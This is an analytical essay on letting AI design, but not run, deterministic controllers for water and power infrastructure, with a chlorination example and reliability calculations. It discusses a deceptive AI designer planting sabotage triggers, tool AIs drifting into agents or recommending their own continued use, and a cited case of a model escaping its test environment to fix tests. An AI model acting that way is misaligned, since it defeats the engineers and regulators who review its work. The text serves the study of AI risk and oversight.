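# Does delegating control design to AI reduce or shift catastrophic risk in critical infrastructure?

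## How a control system works and where an AI can be placed in it

Critical infrastructure means the systems a society cannot do without for long, such as electricity grids, water works, gas networks and railways. Industrial computers run much of the physical equipment in these systems by opening valves, tripping breakers and starting pumps. Engineers call these computers and the devices around them operational technology. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, points out that the logic in operational technology directly affects the physical world. A mistake in that logic can therefore have physical consequences.

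Some authors now propose that AI should write the programs for these computers but never run the plant. Rivelli (2025), in *A Soft Landing into the Singularity*, calls this "mediated control". A large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) designs deterministic control algorithms, which always produce the same output from the same inputs and state. People decide whether to use the algorithms, and ordinary computers execute them. Does this separation make catastrophe less likely, or only move its source to the design stage?

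From here on, reducing catastrophic risk means lowering the expected frequency of catastrophic outcomes, such as the number a country should expect in a century. Shifting it means changing where failures originate, when they appear, how many sites they hit at once, or who can notice them. An arrangement can do both, and the shift can undo the reduction. If 200 sites each have a chance p of a dangerous control failure in a given year, the expected number of failures that year is 200 × p, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, the chance that all 200 sites fail in the same year is p^200, which is effectively zero for any realistic p. If every failure comes from one flaw that all the sites share, that chance is p. A new way of designing controllers could therefore cut p a hundredfold and still make nationwide failure far more frequent, if it replaced independent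 failures with a shared flaw.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, defines AI risk as the probability of a harmful event together with the magnitude of its consequences. Counting only catastrophes fixes the magnitude at the high end, provided "catastrophe" is clearly defined.

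*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), a paper on governing AI in infrastructure, describes the "safety components" of water, gas and electricity systems as parts whose failure may endanger health, safety or property and seriously disrupt operations. Physical harm at one site becomes a catastrophe when it spreads to other systems or when nobody can restore service quickly. In an example of this spread from NIST, a microwave link serving a power grid's control centre fails, and the operators can no longer monitor the grid. A large generating unit goes offline, a substation loses power, and the imbalance cascades into a blackout over a wide area. Water treatment, refineries and pipelines then fail because they run on the same electricity.

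Recovery from a failure depends on which nearby systems still work. When a water works loses disinfection, its operators can draw on stored water, switch to another supply, or advise customers to boil their tap water. NHMRC's *A1.8 Chlorination as an example of a critical control point*, part of Australia's drinking-water guidance, lists all three as corrective actions. Switching to another supply helps little if the neighbouring works has the same fault at the same time.

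### The dosing loop at a water works

Chlorination is a good example because it is simple and, according to NHMRC, even short periods of poor performance can seriously endanger public health. In this example, a utility runs 200 drinking-water works and has installed the same chlorine controller at each. Real utilities are less uniform. According to the trade outlet edie's *Disinfection system design must be site specific*, the right control system depends on a site's equipment and operating needs. So the 200 works share a program but differ in settings such as tank size and pump capacity. The figures below are invented for illustration.

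Water enters the works at 1,000 cubic metres an hour, and a flow meter measures this rate. A pump injects chlorine. The water then spends 30 minutes in a contact tank, where the chlorine kills bacteria and reacts with other substances in the water. At the outlet, an analyser measures the remaining free chlorine, known as the residual. The flow meter and the analyser are the sensors. The Government of Ontario's *Residual chlorine analyzers technical bulletin* (2012) sets out a legal duty to monitor the free residual with continuous equipment wherever a works uses chlorine for primary disinfection.

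The setpoint is the value the operators want the analyser to show, here 0.5 milligrams per litre. They target the chlorine left in the water (the residual) rather than the amount added (the dose) because dirty water uses up more chlorine than clean water, and only the residual disinfects.

A programmable logic controller (PLC) connects the sensors to the pump. It is a rugged computer that repeats one short cycle: read the sensors, compute, send a command. Hach's *Wastewater Disinfection*, a manufacturer's guide, describes a common way to do the computing, and the arithmetic carries over to drinking water. A feed-forward part multiplies the flow by a dose that an operator has entered. A feedback part then corrects the result from the measured residual:

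feed rate = flow × (dose + Kp × error + Ki × accumulated error)

The error is the setpoint minus the measured residual, and Kp and Ki are constants that a designer chooses. With a dose of 2 milligrams per litre, the feed-forward part alone gives 2 kilograms of chlorine an hour. If the analyser reads 0.4 instead of 0.5 and Kp is 1, the proportional term adds 0.1 to the dose, and the feed rises to 2.1 kilograms an hour. The accumulated term keeps growing for as long as the shortfall lasts, so it corrects for slow changes in the water. The choice of constants matters because the reading at the outlet describes water that received its chlorine half an hour ago. If Ki is too high, the controller keeps adding chlorine after it has added enough, then cuts back too far.

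The PLC sends its command to the actuator, the dosing pump, and the new dose shows up at the analyser after the delay, closing the loop. If the analyser fails, staff can run the pump at an established rate (open loop) or set it by hand. A control centre above this loop collects readings from each works at intervals of seconds or minutes and can send down new setpoints.

Many PLCs have a physical key switch, and NIST advises operators to leave it in the "Run" position unless someone is actively programming the device. Under mediated control, the AI's work takes effect in the plant only when a person turns that key and loads a new program.

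The works also needs something that acts when the controller has failed. A protection layer is a safeguard that can stop an accident by itself, and an automatic one with its own sensors and logic is called a safety instrumented system. Emergency shutdown at a chemical plant is the standard example. At the water works, a separate analyser and logic unit monitor the chlorine residual. If it rises too high, they stop the chlorine feed, and if it falls too low, they stop water leaving the works. A designer who considered only overdoses would have the system stop the chlorine feed in both cases, which would make an underdose worse.

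According to Rausand's *System Reliability Theory*, a safeguard counts as a layer only if it has been shown to be unable to fail from the same cause as any other layer counted. Its designers must also have addressed both random and systematic failures, and the plant must be able to check it regularly.

### Random faults, systematic faults and wrong specifications

In the ILO Encyclopaedia, Ron Bell, a past chair of the international working group on functional safety, distinguishes random hardware failures, which come from wear and tear, from systematic faults, which come from errors in specification and design and make a system fail under particular conditions. Dosing pumps, for example, wear out at different times across 200 works, so the utility can estimate how many will fail next year and keep spares. An error in the controller's program is a systematic fault, present in all 200 copies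 from the day of installation but with no effect until the conditions that trigger it occur.

The international standard IEC 61508 defines a systematic failure as one tied deterministically to a cause that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documents can remove. It defines a random failure as one that results from degradation of the hardware. In *Systematic and random error in systems*, a mailing-list exchange among safety engineers, Morgan (2018) finds the second definition incomplete, citing stray photons that flip a bit in memory. Such borderline cases exist but matter little for software, because a program does not wear out. Every fault that an AI writes into a program is therefore systematic.

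At the 200 works, swapping a broken part for an identical spare does not help, because the spare carries the same program. The works cannot recover until somebody has found the error, corrected it and loaded the correction everywhere. The usual reliability figures may also leave out systematic faults like this one. *Random versus Systematic Failures*, by the safety consultancy exida, reports that the standards committee decided to count only random failures in its probabilistic analysis, reasoning that a change could fix a systematic failure permanently. A change can do this only once somebody knows about the failure.

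Whether all 200 works fail together depends on the trigger. A sudden change of acidity in one river affects one works, while a calendar error affects all of them in the same minute. A wet winter falls between these cases.

Engineers catch systematic faults with two kinds of check. Verification asks whether the program does what its specification demands. Validation asks whether the specification demands the right thing. (Water engineers use these words differently. For NHMRC, verification includes calibrating equipment and sampling the finished water for bacteria.)

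The dosing controller shows how a program can pass verification and fail validation. How well chlorine disinfects depends on the product of the residual and the contact time (C.t). At 0.5 milligrams per litre for 30 minutes, the product is 15. Suppose the specification requires only that the controller hold the residual at 0.5. When demand peaks and water passes through the tank in 15 minutes, the product drops to 7.5. The controller still meets its specification and passes every test against it, but the water is under-disinfected. An alarm on the residual does not sound, because the analyser shows 0.5 throughout.

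Someone has to notice the problem by other means. Customers complain when water tastes of too much chlorine, but they can't taste that it spent too little time in a tank. Samples of finished water can reveal poor control, but only after the fact. The Irish Environmental Protection Agency's *Drinking Water Advice Note 15* reports that the agency's audits of works with too much aluminium in the treated water pointed to poor control of coagulation, an earlier treatment step, as the likely cause.

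### Four placements of an AI model

An AI model can be used in this plant in at least four ways, which differ in what still depends on the model once the system is in service.

A model is in the loop when its outputs affect the process while the process runs, even if it only sends each works a new setpoint every few minutes from the control centre. The next dose then depends on whether the model answers in time, whether today's water resembles its training data and, for a language model, the randomness that developers usually build into its outputs. *SoK* (2026), a survey of advanced AI in critical infrastructure, lists actions that outpace operators' responses among the immediate risks. CISA and its partners similarly warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them, and they conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such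 plants. The AI that their guidance places at PLC level is a lightweight predictive model for tasks like spotting anomalies or balancing loads. Fallbacks can limit how much the process depends on a model. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) requires that even a fully AI-controlled system can drop to lower levels of automation after a fault, so that people can intervene in fine detail.

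If the model only advises, it might recommend a higher setpoint before a storm or report that an analyser is drifting, and the operator decides what to do. The PLC keeps dosing when the model goes offline, but the operator's understanding of the plant depends on the model. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely on such a system may miss what it misses, and may lose the skill to run the equipment without it. They suggest putting its recommendations through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes, which slows the advice down but gives someone a reason to review it.

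Rivelli's proposal centres on the AI designer, which writes or tunes the controller before deployment. *When control meets large language models*, a survey by Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), separates direct uses like this, where the model helps to design a controller, from indirect ones, where it supports the related research, for instance by drafting simulation code. The two are not always independent. If one model writes both the dosing program and the simulated water works on which engineers test it, the same mistake about contact time can appear in both, and the program will pass the test despite it.

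After deployment, the dosing program would keep running even if the developer permanently shut down the model. It would still contain the model's choices of constants, alarm limits and response to a missing reading. Some dependence on the model also remains, because control programs need changes. When someone replaces an analyser or the river gets warmer, an engineer has to modify code that no person wrote. Rivelli therefore requires extensive comments and documentation, and lets experts ask the model to explain a system that is nearly too complex for people to understand. The people who approve the next version would then rely partly on the model's explanation of its own design.

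The boundary between designing and running a controller also depends on how often the program changes. A model that rewrites the controller once a year, with a review each time, is a designer, while one that rewrites it every hour without a review is part of the control loop. CISA and its partners address the cases in between by asking for points of human intervention wherever AI is "actively updating control logic". *Resilience Meets Autonomy* describes a human gatekeeper who must approve any high-impact action before the system takes it. Mediated control also requires human approval, but the person approves the program once, and it then acts millions of times.

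In the remaining placement, the AI also designs the protection layer. The model still does not run any part of the system after deployment, but the claim that the layers are independent now depends on its design work. In the contact-time example, if the model took the specification to require a steady residual, it may well have designed a shutdown system that monitors the residual too. Neither the controller nor the shutdown system would then react at peak demand, even though they have separate sensors, wiring and logic units. This would violate Rausand's condition that there be no potential for a common cause, and inspecting the hardware would not reveal the problem. An engineering firm that builds both systems from one document can also make the same mistake twice, so the fair comparison is with what such firms actually do, not with perfect independence.

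## The argument for letting AI write the controller but not run it

The case for mediated control starts with human error. Rivelli, of the University of Padua, points out that surgeons use checklists and nuclear operators follow written procedures because fatigue, stress and bias make people unreliable. He cites research that describes the brain as a machine for drawing uncertain inferences from noisy signals. Language models are uncertain too, because they estimate how likely each possible next word is and usually draw one at random. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, some of them false. Society has been replacing human judgement with fixed rules wherever mistakes can do serious harm, and Rivelli finds it paradoxical to hand the same systems to a machine that is uncertain in a similar way. He fears "whimsical" governance, in which decisions look reasonable most of the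 time but become arbitrary under some conditions.

Rivelli posted the paper as a preprint in March 2025. It reports no experiments, and he describes the proposal as a thought experiment or, at most, a very general guideline. The proposal concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a broad range of intellectual work. He wants AGI to design rules for economies as well as power plants, which is a much harder task than designing a chlorine controller.

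The framework has four parts:

- An AI designs the algorithms. Rivelli calls it a "meta-programmer" because he expects it to devise general methods for producing controllers as well as individual ones. Its randomness counts as an asset here, since it is a source of new ideas.
- The product is a deterministic algorithm in an ordinary programming language, or a written procedure that people can follow as strictly as a computer would.
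- People decide whether and how to use it, possibly with AI assistance. Ideally elected bodies would decide, or even voters in a referendum.
- A conventional computer executes the algorithm.

He requires the code to consist of self-contained modules, arranged in levels, so that engineers can test each one alone and still see how the whole fits together. Operators must monitor the program both in simulation and in service. The model must also document its reasons for each design choice and relate every module to the purpose of the system. In the dosing controller, a comment on the feedback module would have to explain that it holds the chlorine residual steady to disinfect the water. A reviewer who reads that comment might ask whether a steady residual is enough, a question the equation alone would not prompt.

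### Repeatability and correctness

The argument depends on treating deterministic control as reliable. Rivelli writes that the deterministic nature of classical algorithms "guarantees the reliability of control". But determinism only guarantees that the controller will issue the same command whenever its sensor readings and stored memory are the same. It doesn't limit the range of conditions in which that command is dangerous. For example, a controller that shuts off the chlorine whenever the flow exceeds 1,800 cubic metres an hour is deterministic, yet it is dangerous at high flow.

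Repeatable errors can be worse than random ones. If a live model gets the dose badly wrong in one random minute out of 1,000, the water from that minute mixes with properly dosed water in the contact tank, and little harm follows. A fixed program that underdoses whenever the flow is high will underdose through the whole evening peak, at every treatment works that uses it. On a power grid, random errors could be more dangerous than repeatable ones, because one wrongly opened breaker may be enough to start a cascade of failures.

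The main benefit of determinism is that once engineers have tested a controller in one condition, they know what it will always do in that condition. After a failure, they can also replay the recorded readings to reproduce it. By contrast, a live model that errs one time in 1,000 in some condition will pass a single test of that condition 99.9 per cent of the time. But engineers cannot test a deterministic controller in every condition. For example, ten sensors with 100 distinguishable readings each allow 10^20 combinations, not counting the controller's memory.

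A short PLC program is better than a language model because people can read it and prove things about it, not because it is deterministic. Rivelli himself notes that language models are deterministic programs at the lowest level and that the randomness comes from sampling. If a developer made the model always pick the most likely word, the same readings would in principle always produce the same command. Few engineers would trust it with the dosing pump even then, because nobody can examine its billions of parameters and work out how it will respond to an unfamiliar reading. The case for mediated control should therefore rest on people's ability to read the code and prove things about it, which means the case weakens as the code grows.

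Another problem is that Rivelli compares his framework with AGI in direct control. He anticipates the objection that this is a straw man because serious safety researchers do not advocate it, and replies that popular enthusiasm for AI plays down the need for control and can influence decision-makers. That influence may be real, but the water works in his running example already uses deterministic code, which engineers could have written. Compared with engineers' code, the AI's code is no safer for being deterministic, because both are. Which is safer depends on how often each contains errors and how far those errors spread.

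Randomness does not disappear from the arrangement either. It moves to the day of design. Suppose a model produces a dangerously flawed dosing program in 1 per cent of its attempts, and no check catches the flaw. A utility that generates one program and copies it to 200 works has a 1 per cent chance of a flaw at all 200. If it generated a separate program for each works, and the flaws were independent, it would have an 87 per cent chance of at least one flawed works but practically no chance of 200. (Programs from the same model would probably share many flaws, so the real contrast would be smaller.)

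Compared with a model in the loop, the separation still removes a good deal:

| Source of failure | Model in the loop | AI designer |
|---|---|---|
| Random output | The same readings can produce different commands | Ends once engineers fix the program, but affects which program they get |
| Manipulation through inputs | Planted text or data can change commands while the plant runs | Planted text can reach the model only during design; false sensor readings can still mislead the program |
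| Updates to the model | Plant behaviour may change when the developer replaces the model | Existing programs stay the same; the next revision may differ |
| Errors of specification and design | Remain | Remain, and every site with a copy has them |
| Concealed intent | The model can respond to events as they happen | The model must put any harmful behaviour into the code in advance |

Resistance to manipulation is perhaps the clearest gain. If a live model reads maintenance notes, someone who plants an instruction in them may be able to change the dose. The dosing program reads numbers and cannot take instructions in English.

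### When the model writes the wrong algorithm

Rivelli concedes that it looks paradoxical to let a system known for whimsical output write safety-critical code. He writes that simply asking a current model for an algorithm to run a nuclear power plant would be irresponsible and probably disastrous. He proposes that engineers test each module, then the modules together, then the whole system, including with simulated faults and hostile inputs. For the most critical parts, they would use formal verification, a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. Human experts would review and refine the design over several rounds, and developers would train the model on specialised material that includes verified code. He expects these measures to reduce the risk significantly but not remove it.

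This is roughly what a careful firm would do with code from any source, and it protects well against programming mistakes. If the feedback term has the wrong sign, even a basic simulation should show it. The process is much weaker against a wrong specification, such as the one that requires only a steady residual, under which the contact-time error would pass. Rivelli leaves goals and specifications to people, but such failures are only partly human errors that would occur anyway, because no specification covers everything. If a specification omits what to do when the analyser stops sending readings, the model fills the gap, and the reviewers may never learn that there was a choice to make.

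Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, raised a similar concern about proofs that an AI is safe. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was criticising an institute that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. He quoted Wei Dai's comment that cryptographers often prove a design secure and later discover that the proof was wrong or used the wrong formal definition of security. Karnofsky thought this understated the danger, because the formal definition might not capture what the programmers meant, what they meant might itself be disastrous, or the AI's model of the world might be wrong. Similar errors could occur at the water works. An engineer might write the wrong limit into the specification or believe that a steady residual is sufficient, or the proof might assume that water moves through the tank more slowly than it does.

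Deterministic code can also surprise people who have read every line of it. Some programs show weak emergence, meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to run them. For example, some cellular automata, which are grids of cells that follow very simple rules, produce patterns that no shortcut can predict. Rivelli acknowledges that this brings back some of the unpredictability he wanted to remove. He would choose algorithms that engineers have formally verified to be free of weak emergence. Where that is impossible, he would rely on continued testing, anomaly detection and debugging.

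The first remedy is stricter than a plant needs. Operators do not have to predict every dose as long as they know that it stays within safe limits. If the last line of the program caps the dose at 4 milligrams per litre, engineers can prove that the program will never command more, however strange the rest of the code is. A safe minimum is harder to establish because it depends on the water. The second remedy reveals emergent behaviour only after it has begun. Correcting algorithms based on their real-world performance works well when a fault first appears as a nuisance, but it comes too late when the fault first appears as a regional blackout, unless the monitor can also override the program.

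### When the designer hides something

A sufficiently capable designer might plant a flaw on purpose. Rivelli calls this the "stealth" singularity and admits that no framework can guarantee protection against it. He claims only that mediated control gives a deceptive AI fewer openings. The model has a narrow job, and its training covers science and engineering rather than all of human culture, so it should learn less about manipulation. Experts guide the design, and people decide whether to deploy it. A deterministic program then runs the plant, and it has no agency and cannot deceive.

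Some of these protections are weaker than they sound. Giving the model a narrow job does not limit what it can write into the code. *Tools versus agents* warns that developers may need to give an AI goals during development and then fail to remove them completely. The AI would then pursue what remained of those goals through the people who carry out its plans. Restricting the training data might make the model worse at manipulating people, but the data would still teach programming, which is the skill needed to hide a trigger in a control program.

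The last protection is the strongest, though not quite for the reason Rivelli gives. A program has no intentions, but it can carry out its designer's. If the designer has written an instruction to open every breaker on a certain date, every copy will execute it, because the program is deterministic. The protection is strong because the designer has to commit to any sabotage before deployment, with little knowledge of the circumstances and in code that suspicious people can examine for as long as they like, whereas a live model can observe the operators and choose when to act. That makes sabotage considerably harder, provided the people examining the code can understand it.

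The decision to deploy can also be influenced. Rivelli points out that other language models, used for art or entertainment, could spread fake news and sway the public deliberation on which his framework relies. He also asks "who controls the prompts?" He regards this as the old problem of distributing political power, which humanity has already had to face with nuclear weapons, and sees no obvious reason why AI designers would make it worse. There is at least one reason in infrastructure, because whoever writes the prompt for a controller shared by 200 waterworks has more influence over the water supply than an engineer who programs the controller for one of them.

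### When fixed rules are too rigid or too complex

Deterministic rules may be too inflexible for some of the systems Rivelli has in mind, such as the world economy. The algorithms might be impossible to design, or too slow to run in real time, and operators might turn back to neural networks. Rivelli accepts much of this. He would reserve mediated control for safety-critical systems and tolerate some loss of performance there. He also argues that many real systems are complex only within bounds, so that sufficiently good deterministic control may be possible. (To critics who foresee a joyless society under algorithmic rule, he gives a related answer: keep the algorithms to "systems of necessity" such as infrastructure.)

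This is persuasive for a water works, where a short equation can already do most of the dosing. For harder cases he proposes hybrids, which are more troublesome. In these, a deterministic core handles control while probabilistic AI modules process inputs, detect anomalies or tune parameters, under supervision and within limits. If an AI module adjusts Ki while the plant runs, a model is back in the loop. Tight limits on Ki would contain the damage it could do, but safety would then come from the limits rather than from keeping the model out.

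Rivelli makes a more damaging admission, that code for very complex systems could exceed human understanding despite the modules and the documentation, which would undermine oversight. Yet he also lists as an advantage that an AGI could design algorithms far more complex than human programmers can manage. The proposal is therefore safest when the AI adds least, because if people can follow the code, engineers could probably have written it themselves, and the AI mainly saves time and money. The people who approve the code are least able to judge it when engineers could not have built it. Formal proof can weaken this link between added benefit and weaker oversight, because a reviewer who trusts the proof needs to understand only the specification, but it then matters even more that the specification is right.

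### The debate about AI that answers but does not act

Rivelli sums up his message as "solutions, not actions", an idea that people worried about advanced AI have debated for years. In a 2012 essay, Karnofsky called it "tool AI" and gave the example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. A tool and an agent both calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D, but the tool then summarises the calculation for the user, while the agent executes A. If programmers can separate calculation from execution, they can leave out the execution, and Karnofsky saw no reason to expect deception from a program that merely displays its results.

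An AI designer is a tool in this sense, but the controller it writes acts automatically. A driver can see the road and ignore a direction that leads into a lake, but the dosing program runs the pump without anyone checking each command. The user's main chance to reject a bad suggestion therefore comes before its consequences are visible.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom devoted a chapter to this idea in his 2014 book on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to that chapter, he distinguished oracles, which answer questions, from genies, which carry out a command and wait for the next, and sovereigns, which act on their own. He suggested that people might do better to ask an AI for blueprints than to build a genie and physically contain it, which is very nearly mediated control. The guide also discusses having an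 AI describe its plans in advance, but suggests that this is unlikely to help when the AI is wrong about what people value. The description has to be a summary, and an AI that does not know which detail would alarm people cannot draw attention to it. Nearly the same objection applies to control design. If a model has treated the residual as the measure of disinfection, it will show reviewers excellent-looking charts of the residual, so the reviewers need to choose some of the charts themselves.

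Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, doubted that anyone could build an AI that only answers questions. In a response quoted in the guide, he argues that such an AI would still need goals to pick a good answer from an enormous number of possible ones and to decide how to acquire the knowledge for it. A weaker version of this argument applies to control design. A model that tunes a controller searches for settings that score well on some criterion, and it may find ones that do so for reasons nobody intended. For example, if engineers ask for fewer alarms, the simplest solution is to widen the alarm limits.

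Bostrom had a stronger version of this worry, that a tool's internal search may "develop unplanned agent-like behavior", in the wording of SuperSummary's *Plot Summary* of *Superintelligence*. He suggested in the book that an explicitly agent-like structure could make a superintelligence more predictable and transparent. Under mediated control, the finished program is meant to be transparent, so the AI designer's inner structure matters less as long as people can understand the program. But the designer's access to other systems still matters. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to a book on AI risk, argues that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents, and cites an OpenAI model, o1, that broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. If an AI designer can alter the simulated water works on which engineers test its controllers, it could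 invalidate the test without intending to deceive anyone.

Even if tools are feasible, people may not stick to them. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that agents will win economically because waiting for a human to approve each step is slow. If the human accounts for half the delay in a trading system, no improvement to the rest can make it more than twice as fast. This argument is weaker against mediated control than against tools that give advice hour by hour. The PLC already adjusts the pump without waiting for anyone, so removing the human reviewer would not speed up the dosing. Review does slow revisions, however, which creates pressure to shorten it. If a revision takes ten weeks, nine of them for review, a model that designs instantly saves only one week, and saving more requires a shorter review. Gwern also expects users to check a tool's answers less as they come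 to trust it. Regulation and the fear of rare or correlated disasters are both strong in infrastructure, and Gwern concedes that they may slow the move to agents.

Gwern's other argument is that agents learn better because they can choose which data to collect. This is a serious point in control engineering, where a good way to learn how a contact tank responds is to change the dose and watch the analyser. A designer that has only old records may never have seen the works at double its usual flow, so there is a technical reason to connect it to the live plant. Karnofsky's answer to this kind of argument is that the tool treats its data as fixed and openly proposes what else to measure. Engineers at the water works could then run the test themselves. But he also suggested that developers could let the AI skip particular review steps once those steps had proved to work. Each decision to skip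 a step may be sensible, but after enough of them the designer is running experiments on the water supply.

The AI that designs the controller might also recommend its own continued use. *Tools want to become agents* observes that a tool looking for the best plan within its owner's resources will find that the AI itself is one of the most capable of them. By this reasoning, the best chlorine controller may be one that consults a model every hour, which Rivelli's hybrids would come close to permitting. A utility can rule this out in the specification if it accepts a controller that performs somewhat worse.

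Much of this debate concerns AI far more capable than a water works needs, but ordinary errors matter too. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* proposed AI services as an alternative to general-purpose agents. The *Book Review* of that work on the blog Slate Star Codex counts bugs that testing misses among the relatively mild dangers that would remain. "Mild" may be fair for a bug in a single service, but it is harder to accept for a bug in a controller that a whole country's water works share.

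The website Keep The Future Human, which revives the tool idea, asks anyone who guarantees an autonomous system's safety to state its probability of failure and justify that figure. Rivelli offers reasons for confidence, such as testing, proof and human review, but does not estimate the probability of failure.

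## What reliability calculations say

Process engineers routinely estimate the kind of figure that Rivelli leaves out. In layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA), they start with the frequency of an initiating event, which is a failure that would lead to an accident if nothing stopped it. They then multiply it by the chance that each safeguard fails:

accident frequency = frequency of initiating event × PFD of layer 1 × PFD of layer 2 × ...

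Probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that a protection layer fails when needed. Multiplying the initiating event's frequency by each layer's PFD gives a valid accident frequency only if the layers fail independently of each other and of the initiating event.

*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance that followed the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, requires each layer of protection to detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time, without help from any other layer. An alarm alone does not qualify, because somebody has to respond to it and shut a valve. In the simplest form of the analysis, two safeguards that share a sensor, a valve or an operator count as one. An inspector can find all of these on site, but it is harder to tell whether two safeguards had the same designer.

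### When the AI designs the layers as well

The numbers in this example are illustrative. At one water works, a controller written by engineers causes a serious chlorine overdose 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. A shutdown system with its own analyser should then stop the dosing pump, but it fails on demand with probability 0.01. If it fails, an alarm with another separate analyser should prompt an operator to stop the pump by hand, and this backup fails with probability 0.1. Overdosed water therefore reaches customers 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years.

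Now suppose an AI designs a controller that causes an overdose only 0.01 times a year, a tenth as often as before. If the two layers are designed independently, the risk also falls tenfold, to 1 in 100,000 a year.

Suppose instead that the same AI designs the layers too. It assumes that a reading at the very top of an analyser's range means the analyser is broken, so it programs both the shutdown system and the alarm to ignore such readings. In a severe overdose the analysers really do read at the top of their range, and neither layer reacts. If this happens in 2 per cent of overdoses, and the layers fail independently in the rest, the accident frequency is

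0.01 × (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001) ≈ 0.00021 a year

That is about 2.1 in 10,000, about twice the figure before AI was used, even though the controller is ten times more reliable. The AI has made the works less safe if one misunderstanding defeats both layers in more than about 0.9 per cent of overdoses.

Better protection makes the break-even share smaller. If independent layers would both fail in only one overdose in 10,000, instead of one in 1,000, a shared misunderstanding in 0.09 per cent of overdoses would cancel the gain from the better controller. Plants with excellent safeguards therefore have the most to lose from having one designer produce both the controller and the protection layers.

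But this comparison is biased in the engineers' favour because it leaves out the chance that their layers fail for a shared reason. If a misunderstanding makes both of the engineers' layers fail in 0.5 per cent of overdoses, the original works has an accident frequency of about 6 in 10,000 a year, nearly three times that of the works designed entirely by AI.

| Who designs what | Overdoses the controller causes per year | Share that a common misunderstanding lets past both layers | Accidents per 10,000 years |
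|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers design everything; layers independent | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| AI designs the controller, engineers the layers; layers independent | 0.01 | 0 | 0.1 |
| AI designs everything | 0.01 | 2% | 2.1 |
| Engineers design everything, with some shared errors | 0.1 | 0.5% | 6 |

Once shared errors dominate, the accident frequency is roughly the controller's failure rate times the share of failures that get past both layers. A tenfold better controller then pays off unless the AI's layers share errors about ten times as often as the engineers' layers do. So the calculation depends on a ratio that nobody can read off from the quality of the controller. (Experiments with separately written programs have found that people's errors coincide more often than chance would predict, so zero is the wrong figure for engineers.)

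Operators' own safety studies also give little reason to assume that protection layers are independent. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 LOPA studies that operators of fuel storage sites had sent to the British safety regulator. Many failed to show that their layers were independent, often because the same level gauge or PLC seemed to appear in more than one. One company counted the failure of a tank gauge as a possible cause of overfill, then counted that gauge's alarm as a protection layer. The reviewers took the studies at face value and had no other knowledge of the sites, so their findings concern the analyses, not how often layers designed by people actually fail together.

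Treating the controller's improvement and the shared errors as separate quantities is also a problem because the AI may remove mostly the failures that the layers would have caught anyway. Suppose that, of every 1,000 overdoses the engineers' controller causes, two come from an error in the specification that also defeats both layers. The AI, working from the same specification, eliminates 900 of the 1,000 overdoses but not those two, which now make up 2 per cent of the remaining 100. The controller causes a tenth as many overdoses, but the accident frequency falls only from 3.0 to 2.1 in 10,000 a year.

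The fuel-storage guidance would not normally let an operator claim the tenfold improvement. The lowest rate an operator can claim for an ordinary control system is 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour, or about 0.09 a year, even if the historical record looks better. Operators can claim a lower rate only if they design and run the whole system to IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety instrumented systems. One reason for the limit is that minor changes to ordinary control software may not get the same scrutiny as changes to a safety system. The limit seems sensible for a controller that an AI can rewrite in minutes.

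The other inputs are often weak too. According to Chambers and colleagues, the studies usually assumed a 0.1 probability that an operator's response to an alarm would fail, a figure copied from the standard without justification (the example above also uses it). Across the 15 studies, the estimated total frequency of events that could start an overfill ranged from about 0.0002 to about 12 a year. Some of that spread must reflect real differences between sites, but the reviewers also found that data quality varied widely. Only one study tested how a wrong assumption would change its result. At the AI-designed water works, raising the shared share from zero to 2 per cent multiplies the result by about twenty, so a single figure without such a test would be close to useless.

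### Two hundred works at once

LOPA normally deals with one site. The fuel-storage guidance cites a British criterion under which an event that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. The criterion applies to a single major industrial activity, such as everything one company runs in one location. If an accident at a water works could kill that many people, 200 works could each meet the criterion with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year, yet the country would average one such accident every 50 years. The guidance warns that the combined risk from ten or more tanks at one site may need a separate assessment, but adding up the risks does not show whether the tanks would fail together.

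Suppose again that each of the 200 works has a 1 per cent chance of a dangerous controller failure in a year. The utility then averages two failures a year, whether they are independent or all come from one shared flaw. Independent failures will almost certainly never hit all 200 works at once. A shared flaw makes all 200 fail together in one year out of 100 on average, with no failures in the other years. An analysis that reports only expected frequency gives the same result for both cases.

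A more realistic case mixes independent and shared failures. Suppose the AI cuts the average from two failures a year to 0.2, and half of those come from a shared flaw. The flaw then causes an average of 0.1 failures a year, which means a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of losing all 200 works. The effect on expected harm depends on how harm grows with the number of works failing at once. If 200 simultaneous failures do 200 times the harm of one, the AI has cut expected harm tenfold. If they do more than 3,800 times the harm of one (19 times the harm of 200 separate failures), the AI has increased it.

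A factor of 19 seems high for a fault that customers can deal with by boiling their water, since 200 towns can do that almost as easily as one. It seems much less extreme for faults that force the works to stop supplying water, because a utility that can send tankers to two towns a year can't send them to 200 on the same day. Simultaneous failures may be even worse for power grids, because engineers often restore a blacked-out area with electricity from a neighbouring area that still has power.

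### How much testing can show

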